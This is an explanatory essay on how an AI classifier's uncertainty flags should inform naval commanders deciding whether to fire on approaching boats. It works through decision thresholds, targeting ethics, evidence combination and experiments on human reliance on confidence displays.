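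With a penalty of 100 for each missed attacker or wrongful attack and 1 for each boat looked at, the classifier doesn't help a commander who can only fire or hold fire. Holding fire on all 1,000 boats misses 10 attackers, for a total penalty of 1,000. Firing after every confident alert misses seven fewer attackers but adds seven wrongful attacks, so the total stays the same. Looking at every boat without using the classifier also gives a total of 1,000. Looking at only the 59 boats that trigger alerts reduces the total to 159, which is 59 for the looks plus 100 for the one attacker that triggers no alert.

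*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines a signal's value as how much it reduces expected loss when someone uses it optimally. By that measure, the classifier is worth 841 if the crew takes a closer look at its alerts and nothing otherwise. The flags add value only when the crew can't check every alert. A crew with time to check 14 will find seven attackers by checking the confident alerts, but only about two by picking alerts at random.

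Real looks also make mistakes. Doctors face the same problem when they have to decide whether to test a patient, treat at once or do neither. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review a method for this by Pauker and Kassirer. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. If h is the share of attackers that a look correctly reports as hostile, and f the share of harmless boats that it wrongly reports as hostile, then looking can help only when p lies between

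fW / (fW + hM) and (1 − f)W / ((1 − f)W + (1 − h)M)

Suppose the patrol craft correctly identifies about 90 percent of attackers and 90 percent of harmless boats. If the two mistakes are equally bad, its report can change the decision only when the chance of attack is between 10 and 90 percent. A flagged alert, at 4.4 percent, falls outside that range. Even a report of "hostile" would raise the chance of attack only to about 30 percent, and the commander would still hold fire. For the trip to be worthwhile, the patrol would have to wrongly report fewer than about 4 percent of harmless boats as hostile. Counting the drawbacks of sending the patrol would narrow the useful range further.

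### When a missed attack costs far more

Suppose the boat could sink a warship with its crew, and the staff raise the loss assigned to a miss to 10,000. The threshold for firing falls to just under 1 percent. After a flagged alert, the average loss is now 444 for holding fire and 96 for firing, but still 1 for looking. Looking remains by far the best choice. But if there is no time to look, the rule is to fire at a boat that is 96 percent likely to be harmless. A commander who followed it for all 45 flagged boats would attack 43 harmless ones to stop two attackers.

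One percent of all boats are attackers, which is slightly above the new threshold. By this arithmetic, even a commander with no classifier would do better to fire at every boat that approached the harbour than to hold fire, since the loss would be 99,000 rather than 100,000.

The inputs are part of the problem. The figure of 10,000 determines the answer, but nobody measured it. The 4.4 percent comes from only two attackers among 45 boats, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 percent, a range that includes the threshold. The list of choices also leaves out firing a warning shot and moving away. Better inputs would not solve the problem, though, because the calculation will justify firing at almost anyone if missing an attacker is treated as bad enough.

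In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque objects to the balancing itself. He argues that balancing alone would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians, because it ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die. He proposes that soldiers must at least reasonably believe the target is a combatant, and that the certainty required above that minimum should vary with the stakes. Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* describes the minimum as a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. By that standard, neither a flagged alert nor a confident one is enough for the commander to fire, because even a confident alert has only an even chance of being correct.

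Not everyone accepts the whole argument. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) keeps a minimum level of certainty, a preponderance of the evidence, but argues that giving killing extra weight above that minimum counts the same consideration twice. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject any particular threshold of certainty because it does not match how armed forces choose targets. The law of war also has its own rule for cases of doubt.

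Like Haque, doctors set a higher threshold for acting than the arithmetic does. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations usually favour treating one form of tuberculosis once the chance of disease reaches 2 to 3 percent, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. Doctors may give more weight to a death they cause than to one they fail to prevent, and they may also overestimate the harm of treatment. The case for a floor seems stronger at the harbour than in the clinic, because a patient who risks unnecessary treatment also stands to benefit from treatment, whereas a fisherman bears the risk of a wrongful attack for the sake of the warship's crew.

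Requiring a minimum level of certainty before firing will protect some boats that are attackers. Haque argues that soldiers must accept as much risk as it takes to reach the required certainty. For a navy, the same reasoning supports investing much more in time and sensors. If firing is ruled out and missing an attacker counts as a harm of 10,000, a further look that settles whether a boat is an attacker is worth up to 444 on the same scale for each flagged boat.

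### Adding the commander's own information

The commander usually has evidence that the classifier lacks. If that evidence is independent of the alert, she can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose attackers are five times as likely as harmless boats to ignore a radio call. If a flagged boat doesn't answer, the odds that it is an attacker move from 2:43 to 10:43, a chance of 19 percent. After a confident alert, the same silence raises the chance from 50 to 83 percent.

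Independent evidence can make a positive result much more likely to be correct. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, where a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A positive result from only one of them means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both results are positive and the evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1 percent.

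An observation that is equally likely for attackers and harmless boats has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the commander's decision. In 2015 a coalition airstrike in Mosul killed four members of the Razzo family in their homes. According to Just Security, drone footage had shown unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, and the coalition treated this as consistent with its belief that the Islamic State used the buildings. The footage was equally consistent with an ordinary home. In the same way, a course towards the harbour mouth is consistent with an attack, but most fishing boats take that course too.

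Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer when the evidence overlaps. If the operator looks at the picture the classifier has just analysed and agrees with the classifier, the commander may count the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues note that an AI system that reads the same X-ray as an expert adds almost nothing to what the expert knows. Researchers call the mistake of treating such evidence as independent "correlation neglect".

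Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how much to discount overlapping evidence. They call the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has λ. In their model, if the two are equally capable, each logarithm of a likelihood ratio should be multiplied by

1 / (1 + λ)

before adding them. Suppose 1 percent of boats are attacking, and the operator's evidence and the classifier's would each multiply the odds by 9. With no overlap, the chance of attack is 45 percent. With half the clues in common it is 16 percent, and with complete overlap it is 8 percent. An operator who ignores a complete overlap would therefore believe in a 45 percent chance when the real one is 8.

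In the same model, a better AI system can make such a person less accurate, because it gives her more shared evidence to count twice. Trusting the AI too little can partly offset this. Radiologists made both errors in a study by Agarwal and colleagues that *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises. They gave AI predictions too little weight and also neglected the overlap with their own information. Telling them to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but might make the double counting more damaging.

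Kong and colleagues also applied their model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. These people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Their own information overlapped too little with the AI's to show reliably whether they allowed for the overlap, so we can learn little from the data about double-counting on a watch where operator and classifier share a screen.

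Nobody at the harbour can measure λ during an alert, but the commander can ask which observations the classifier did not have. A radio call, the patrol crew's view and the harbour master's knowledge of the owner all add new information, while a second look at the same picture adds little. An intelligence warning of an attack that night raises the odds before any alert, so the commander should count it only once. If engineers have already built it into the score, the commander should not add it again.

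### When calibrated scores are not enough

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead someone who has information of her own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider a decision-maker who follows the sensible rule that if she would act at a given level of confidence, she would also act if her own confidence or the classifier's were higher. They prove that in some situations every policy that follows this rule is worse than the best possible one, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sound guide on average.

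A small example shows how. Suppose the classifier gives 100 boats a score of 40 percent and another 100 a score of 60 percent, mainly because the second group is faster. The operator worries about boats that do not answer the radio. The numbers of attackers are:

| | Score of 40% | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator worried | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Operator not worried | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

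The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 boats scored at 40 percent are attacking, as are 60 of the 100 scored at 60 percent. The operator's worry is also informative, because 55 percent of the boats that worry her are attacking, compared with 45 percent of the others. But among the boats that worry her, the slow, lower-scoring ones are mostly attackers creeping in, while the fast, higher-scoring ones are mostly smugglers. If a boat already worries her, a higher score should therefore make her less alarmed about it.

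If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to intercept the slow boats that worry her and the fast ones that don't, which results in 50 mistakes. The best policy consistent with the principle is to also intercept the fast boats that worry her, which results in 60. To find the better policy, she would have to learn to trust a higher score less in some cases, which few people would think to try.

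The proposed remedy is "human alignment", which requires that the chance of attack never falls when the operator's confidence and the classifier's both rise. Engineers can achieve it by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the operator's confidence. For the boats that worry her, the system would then show 70 percent for the slow ones and 40 percent for the fast ones. The operator has to record her view before she sees the score, and calibrating each group takes more past cases than most harbours have, because attack runs are rare.

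Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could change their guess after seeing an AI's confidence. In three groups, the AI was equally well calibrated, but its confidence aligned with the players' own to different degrees. When a player's first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than players in the third.

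That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of alignment, because the experimenters varied alignment by changing which cards the players saw. A fourth group saw cards chosen the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with corrected AI scores. Correcting the scores is closer to what a navy could do, and the improvement was only about 2 percentage points. The correction removed a little under half of the largest misalignment.

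*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that perfect alignment also makes the best policy simpler, because the decision-maker needs only one cut-off score for each level of her own confidence. The more worried she is, the lower the AI score at which she should act. Learning a few cut-offs takes less experience than learning what to do for every combination of her confidence and the AI's score. But the analysis assumes that she learns the truth after each decision. A commander who sinks a boat may never learn what it was doing, and most watches end without any attack to learn from.

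### Preparing for a weak activity class

A flag on a whole class of activity gives the commander time to prepare. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to develop systems that report when conditions such as weather or lighting affect their competence. Jiangying Zhou of DARPA, quoted by OODA Loop, said people could make a more informed choice if a machine reported which conditions it handled well and where it lacked experience.

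Suppose the harbour system comes with a warning that it is weak at recognising attack runs. The warning also matters for boats the system doesn't flag. If the system misses five of the ten attackers instead of one, the chance that an unflagged boat is attacking rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Checking every unflagged boat is then worthwhile if missing an attacker is at least 189 times as bad as having to make a check, instead of 941 times. So the staff should plan extra checks of boats that the classifier labels "fishing" or "transit", at least near valuable ships.

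Commanders should also settle the rules before the first alert, because an alert leaves only minutes, too little time to debate how much risk to fishermen is acceptable to protect a warship. The rules can state which independent evidence must support an "attack run" label before anyone fires, and what the crew should do if time runs out. They should also record when they were written and for what conditions. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) points out that an assessment made before a mission predicts poorly once the environment or the task changes, and proposes reassessing whenever observations stop matching predictions. At the harbour, fog or an unfamiliar type of boat could trigger such a review.

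Sensors can provide more warning time and independent evidence. For boats approaching at 40 knots, detection at 12 miles instead of six doubles the warning from nine minutes to 18, which may give a patrol craft time to reach them. A radar check on their motion would add much more evidence than a second camera whose software was trained on the same images.

The commander can also change who must approve an action. A closer look takes little effort and can be called off, so the operator should be able to order one without asking. Firing based on a weak class should need approval from someone more senior. That person adds judgement about the stakes, but she adds evidence only if she has information beyond the alert. Otherwise, waiting for her approval takes time that the patrol craft could have spent getting closer to the boat.

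## Does showing people the system's uncertainty improve their decisions?

The calculations so far assume that the operator and the commander use a flag correctly. Experiments suggest that people usually follow an aid's advice more often when it comes with high confidence than when it comes with low confidence. This does not always make their decisions more accurate. Confidence displays helped pilots avoid stalls in a flight simulator, but students choosing vehicles for military missions gained nothing from them overall.

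### Experiments in which it helped

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates on its confidence. The pilots who saw updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

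Both groups knew something about the network's reliability, so the experiment measured what updates add to a fixed reliability figure. At the harbour, this is roughly the difference between flagging individual boats and giving a standing warning about the "attack run" label.

A fixed figure can still be better than none. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three Canadian military experiments on a rifle-mounted device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. The device sends a laser signal to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If no answer comes, the device reports "unknown", which means the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

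As with the harbour's alerts, the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on the base rate. Suppose there are no civilians and a fifth of friends have broken transponders. Then 83 percent of unknowns are enemies if a soldier meets as many enemies as friends, but only 36 percent are if nine in ten of the people the soldier meets are friends.

Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) in which half of the participants were told the predictive value of a device's "unknown" response. The experimenters compared participants' readiness to shoot with that of an ideal soldier, calculated from the share of enemies and the payoff for each outcome. People had trouble estimating the device's reliability themselves, but those who were told the true figure relied on the device more appropriately.

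Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then varied how the device displayed its reliability. Participants relied on it more appropriately when one display showed both the identification and its reliability. They were also better at telling friends from enemies when the display used a graphic that broke up as reliability fell. Du and colleagues describe a similar benefit in a 2016 experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, in which people worked with four drones that sorted targets into friends and enemies. Those who knew how often the drones were right chose a better strategy and performed better.

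### Experiments in which it made no overall difference

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students had 25 seconds to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and visibility to others, allowing for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. For about half of the students, the aid also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The aid was right 90 percent of the time when highly confident and 60 percent of the time when somewhat confident, and these students learned this in training.

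When the aid was only somewhat confident, the labels led students to reject more of its wrong recommendations, but also to reject more of its right ones, take longer and find the work harder. Overall, students who saw the labels were no more accurate, no faster and no more trusting than those who did not.

Psychologists measure how well someone can tell right advice from wrong with a quantity called sensitivity:

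d′ = z(R) − z(W)

R is the share of right advice the person accepts, and W is the share of wrong advice she accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Someone who accepts 84 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice has a sensitivity of about 1. If a low-confidence label makes her warier, so that she accepts 69 percent of right advice and 31 percent of wrong advice, her sensitivity is still about 1. She accepts less advice but is no better at telling right advice from wrong, as happened with the students.

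Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a more detailed display, which showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. A student could see, for instance, that the aid had ignored the rain. This display did improve sensitivity. Students also made correct decisions faster and found the work easier. Sensitivity improved because students accepted more correct advice, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They had been expected to check the detailed display when they most needed it, prompted by a "somewhat confident" label, but the two features together worked no better than the display alone.

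Other experiments also found no benefit. Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019) had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid. Tatasciore and colleagues report that people used the aid no better when it gave the strength of its evidence as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) asked people to find targets among simulated sonar returns. Rings on the screen showed how likely each return was to be a target, but Du and colleagues report that the rings did not seem to improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

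Telling people how often a system is wrong overall can also fail to improve their decisions. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) describes a study in which people used a target recognition system to search images for mines. Those who were told how many false alarms to expect were not significantly better at finding mines than those who weren't.

### Why the results disagree

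Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice was more accurate in some experiments than in others. Their own aid was right 60 percent of the time when it was only somewhat confident. The pilots' aid was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot was usually better off rejecting its advice.

The effect on accuracy can be worked out for the person in the example above, who becomes warier without becoming better at judging advice:

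| How often flagged advice is right | Her correct decisions before she becomes warier | Her correct decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 69% |
| 25% | 59% | 69% |

The same change in behaviour produces a gain of ten percentage points when flagged advice is usually wrong, and no gain when it is usually right. A flag helps mainly when it shifts the chance of a correct answer enough to make a different action best. At the harbour, a flag can change whether the crew should fire, but not whether they should take a closer look, which is worthwhile after any alert if they have time.

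The benefit also depends on what people can do instead of following the advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a model but did not by themselves improve the joint decision. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that one reason was that the result also depends on whether the person has enough knowledge that the model lacks. An uncertainty flag gives an operator reason to doubt the classifier, but if she has only the same blurred picture, her own answer may be no better.

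A third possible reason is workload. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which signal more than one level of danger, have helped people who were doing a second task at the same time. The students in their own study had only one task, so they had less need for a label to direct their attention. A harbour operator watching several boats on a screen is more like the people with two tasks.

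The experiments also differ in other ways. McGuirl and Sarter tested experienced pilots and compared updated confidence with a fixed figure, while Tatasciore and colleagues tested students and compared labels with no labels. The difference between 25 and 60 percent is a good explanation because the arithmetic supports it, but an experiment that varied only that figure would test it much better.

### When the confidence is wrong

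A flag can also do harm. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50 percent), compared with about 26 percent for people in a pilot study.

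The researchers called eight puzzles calibrated because the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called seven miscalibrated because it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. On the other five, the AI had medium confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

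The 18-point gap does not measure the benefit of calibrating a classifier. Even a well-calibrated system is wrong one time in ten when its confidence is 90 percent, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their experiment compares confidence labels that happened to match whether the AI was right with labels that happened not to, on different puzzles. It also had no group that saw the AI's answers without labels, so part of the 20 points comes from the advice itself.

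The experiment is more informative about how readily people follow a nearly uninformative confidence label. The label was correct on eight puzzles, meaning high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one, and misleading on seven, which is barely better than chance. People were still much more willing to accept the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and their accuracy fell sharply when a wrong answer came with high confidence. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, at 2.48 on a four-point scale against 1.87 for low-confidence advice. They rated advice as slightly more useful when the label was correct than when it was misleading, at 2.21 against 2.09, so they may have sensed some of the errors.

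This is worrying for a harbour whose classifier loses its accuracy in fog but still reports high confidence. An operator who has learned to trust high scores in clear weather would have no obvious reason to distrust them in fog.

### Rejecting good advice because it carries a flag

The most common drawback of showing uncertainty in these experiments is that people reject correct advice because it comes with low confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues recount that some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice. That advice was wrong three times out of four, so this was a reasonable shortcut, but it also led the pilots to reject the quarter that was correct.

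The same shortcut would have been a mistake for the students who chose vehicles. The two labels were about equally common, so a student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for one who accepted only the "highly confident" recommendations and reversed the rest. At the harbour, an operator who dismissed every flagged alert would miss two of the nine attackers that the classifier catches, but would have 43 fewer false alarms.

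In the logic puzzles, people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. For people who started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one from the AI, Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio that is above 1 if more of them stayed wrong than switched. It was 0.53 when the AI's confidence was high, 1.44 when it was medium and 5.96 when it was low. The corresponding ratio for people who started out right and saw wrong advice was only 0.46 even at high confidence, so most of them kept their right answer.

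Rejecting good advice can be reasonable. If advice flagged as uncertain is wrong more often than other advice, a sensible person will accept less of it, and she will reject some correct advice because she can't tell in advance which advice is right. Rejection is a mistake when the flagged advice is still better than her own guess, or when she had time to check the advice and did not.

Spain and Bliss (2009) show in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* how hard it is to give a stated confidence its proper weight. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then reported 75, 50 or 25 percent confidence that the image contained an enemy target, and these figures were accurate. On clear images, the students reported a target in 18.4 of 24 cases when the aid's confidence was 75 percent, in 12.5 when it was 50 percent and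 in 8.2 when it was 25 percent.

Spain and Bliss conclude that the students calibrated their behaviour to the aid's confidence, and the numbers of reports closely follow the percentages. But there is a better way to use a percentage than matching it. A student who always reported a target at 75 percent, and never at 25 percent, would have been right three quarters of the time at both levels. The averages imply that the students were right only about 70 percent of the time at each. They had also seen the image themselves, so they should have been able to do better than the aid alone. They seem to have overruled it too often after looking at the image for one second.

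Spain and Bliss were more concerned about false alarms. On clear images with no target, students reported one 36 percent of the time without the aid and 63 percent when the aid's confidence was 75 percent. The researchers compare this to automation bias. But if a false alarm is no worse than a miss, someone who made the best use of the 75 percent rating would have raised even more false alarms and found more targets. The concern is justified where a false alarm is worse than a miss, such as when it can lead to an attack on a fishing boat.

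The aid's reputation also changed how students responded to its stated confidence. Half read that it was an advanced system with excellent test scores, and half read that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid reported 50 percent confidence, the first group reported targets in 15.7 of 24 cases on average, and the second in 12.8. Introducing a classifier to a navy's crews as state of the art may therefore weaken the effect of its uncertainty warnings.

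### Which figure to give people

Figures help operators more when they show how likely a threat is, given that the system has sounded an alert or stayed silent. Predictive values show this, but hit rates show only how often the system detects threats that are present.

Du and colleagues compared these figures in an experiment with 60 students, who had to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while looking for people in drone photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. A detector called out "Danger" when it found a person, and people were present in 30 percent of the trials. Every student used two detectors, one that was right 74 percent of the time and one that was right 90 percent.

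For the less accurate detector, one group learned its predictive values: 54 percent of its alerts were real, and 92 percent of its silences were safe. A second group learned only the overall figure of 74 percent. A third learned that the detector caught 87 percent of threats and stayed silent on 69 percent of the harmless trials. Each group received the same kind of figure for the better detector. The results, with the less accurate detector first, were:

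| What students learned | Silences they left unchecked | Total score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% and 91% | 11.0 and 12.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% and 80% | 10.6 and 12.2 |
| Hit rates and correct silences | 38% and 60% | 9.9 and 11.4 |

Students who knew the detector's predictive values or overall accuracy had significantly higher total scores than those who knew its hit rates. But all three groups detected threats about equally well. Students who knew the predictive values did better because they wasted less time checking photographs when the detector raised no alarm, and so kept the circle on target. Every group knew something about the detector, so the experiment doesn't show whether hit rates are worse than no information.

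Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so if 92 percent of a detector's silences are safe, a person should leave 92 percent of them unchecked. This seems wrong because the silent trials all looked the same to the student, so if checking one wasn't worth the time, neither was checking any other. With the less accurate detector, checking a silent trial could gain at most 8 percent of 5 points, or 0.4 points on average. The best policy was to check every silent trial if a check lowered the tracking score by less than 0.4 points, and otherwise to check none.

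The tradeoff could easily be reversed on a naval watch, because a missed attacker could sink a ship, whereas a missed threat in the study lost a student 5 points. An operator who learns that 99.9 percent of cases without an alarm are safe may check too little unless she also knows how bad the remaining 0.1 percent could be.

### How people read a percentage

Even the right figure may not have the right effect, because people don't treat probabilities at face value. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight people give to a probability p is

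w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The constant γ sets how strong the distortion is. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, a value estimated for Americans in an international survey. With that value, a probability of 90 percent has the effect of about 79 percent, and a flagged alert's 4.4 percent has the effect of about 10 percent.

Nizri and colleagues tried to cancel the distortion by applying the formula in reverse. For people to treat a probability as 80 percent, for example, a display would have to show about 91 percent. They tested this on 150 online workers who saw a forecast of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 workers decided whether to approve loans before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Different groups saw a neural network's raw scores, calibrated scores, or corrected scores.

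Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's choices followed the predictions. This is not very surprising, because the raw scores were off by only about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans. People's choices followed the predictions significantly more closely when they saw scores that were both calibrated and corrected. Correcting the raw scores without calibrating them first improved the match significantly for rain but negligibly for loans.

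The researchers measured how closely people agreed with the predictions but did not compare how good their decisions were. Closer agreement is an improvement only if people had been giving the predictions too little weight. A corrected display would also cause problems at the harbour, where more than one person receives the number. For people to treat the risk as 4.4 percent, the screen would have to show about 1.3 percent. A commander who entered 1.3 percent into Bayes' rule, or compared it with a written threshold, would get the wrong answer. It would be safer to show the true figure and train people to use it.

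Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made an AI system look more confident than it was, and this made people more accurate in some tasks. Fregosi and colleagues warn that exaggerated confidence could make over-reliance worse where the stakes are high. Their warning applies especially to weapons, because people would follow the system's wrong answers more readily as well as its right ones.

Trust ratings are a poor measure of whether a display works. In the rain and loan experiments, trust ratings were about the same for raw, calibrated and corrected scores, even though people's choices differed. Du and colleagues also found no significant difference in trust between groups that checked the silent detector at very different rates. A navy that wants to know whether flags help its operators should record which alerts they check and which they dismiss.

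### Lists of possible classes

Conformal prediction gives people a list of the classes that the classifier can't rule out, instead of a percentage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which people who saw such lists were more accurate than people who saw fixed-length lists with the same guaranteed hit rate. Unlike the fixed-length lists, conformal lists grow when a case is hard, so people can use their length to judge the difficulty.

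Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that showing people a list of possible labels helped most with images unlike the training data, especially when the list was short. On easy images, people did no better with these lists than with the model's top guess or top few guesses, and sometimes did worse.

That result is encouraging for unfamiliar boats, but a short list is also most likely to leave out the true class for these boats.

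### How far students can stand in for commanders

Most of these participants were students or online workers, with the instructor pilots as the main exception. Pilots, students and members of the public all tended to follow confident advice more readily, in tasks from icing to logic puzzles, so naval officers probably do too. The size of the effect, and whether it helps or harms, depends much more on the details of the task than its presence does.

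The students who chose vehicles, searched radar images or watched for threats all learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could find out from experience how reliable a "somewhat confident" rating was. An operator at the harbour rarely gets such feedback, so she could use the flags less well than the students did unless she practises on recorded or simulated cases.

Threats were also far more common in the laboratory than at most harbours, where almost no boat is attacking. They appeared in 30 percent of Du and colleagues' trials and in about half of Spain and Bliss's. Du and colleagues expect predictive values to be even more useful when threats are rare, because the detector is then silent most of the time. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

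Mistakes had trivial consequences in these experiments. The loan task paid an average bonus of 31 cents and treated both kinds of error alike. None of the tasks resembled a choice between the lives of a ship's crew and those of fishermen, so the results are weak evidence about how much confidence a commander would demand before firing. They are better evidence about how operators decide which alerts to check, which is closer to what the students did.

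Experts could benefit either more or less than students from seeing the classifier's uncertainty. An experienced operator has more knowledge to fall back on when the classifier is unsure, so a flag may help her more than it helps a student. But she may also be more attached to her own judgment and dismiss flagged alerts too readily. Tatasciore and colleagues note that tests with experts, for example in nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found benefits from showing how a system reaches its advice. Those tests concerned explanations, which had also helped the students when confidence labels did not, so they don't show whether confidence labels would help experts.

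Bryant's project shows why better evidence is scarce. His experiments used a modified video game, which he admits lacked realism. He planned to follow them with a field test and looked into Bold Quest Plus, an exercise at an air force base in Florida in July 2008, but he cancelled the test. The organisers of such exercises have their own training goals and are reluctant to change their plans for a controlled comparison. At Bold Quest Plus, the forward air controllers, who were among the key people in identifying targets, helped run the exercise and so produced no data.

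A navy could run a simpler test during its own harbour exercises. Staged attackers would approach among ordinary boats, and the system would show its flags on randomly chosen watches and hide them on the others. The navy could then compare the attacks missed, the real alerts dismissed and the time spent on harmless boats to see whether the flags help that crew with that classifier.

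## Why do operators trust a classifier too much or too little?

Operators tend to trust a classifier too much when they can't easily check it or no longer see a reason to. They tend to trust it too little when most of its alerts prove false, when one mistake stands out, or when they are confident in their own judgment. The same operator can make both mistakes during one watch, whether or not the screen shows the classifier's uncertainty.

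In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Students worked with or without an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance at every level of accuracy, with overall probabilities of 27 and 13 percent.

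If these are the shares of wrong advice that students followed and of right advice that they rejected, the totals can still point the other way, because a good aid gives so little wrong advice. Applying the same two rates at each level of accuracy gives:

| Accuracy of the aid | Wrong advice followed, per 100 slides | Right advice rejected, per 100 slides |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 11.7 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 |
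| 60% | 10.8 | 7.8 |

So the better the classifier, the more of the remaining mistakes come from people overruling it.

### Why people stop checking

A long run without visible errors makes checking seem pointless. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more over-reliance errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *The Development of Overtrust* models the process with a robot that feeds a cat while its owner is on holiday. Participants could phone to check on the feeding, but calling meant missing a jungle trip. The robot worked several times and then failed, so participants who had stopped calling missed the failure.

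A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier that errs on 3 percent of its alerts has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting 100 in a row right. The harbour record also comes almost entirely from harmless boats, so it is little evidence of how the classifier performs on attack runs.

Experience with AI also seems to matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft task that *What is Human in Judgment?* later used. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on what they knew, had heard and had used.

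People with the least background had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The rise is small, and the fall is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also not a mistake if the advice is right. It is more telling that, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

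People also changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds hid more of the aircraft, so some of the extra reliance may have been sensible.

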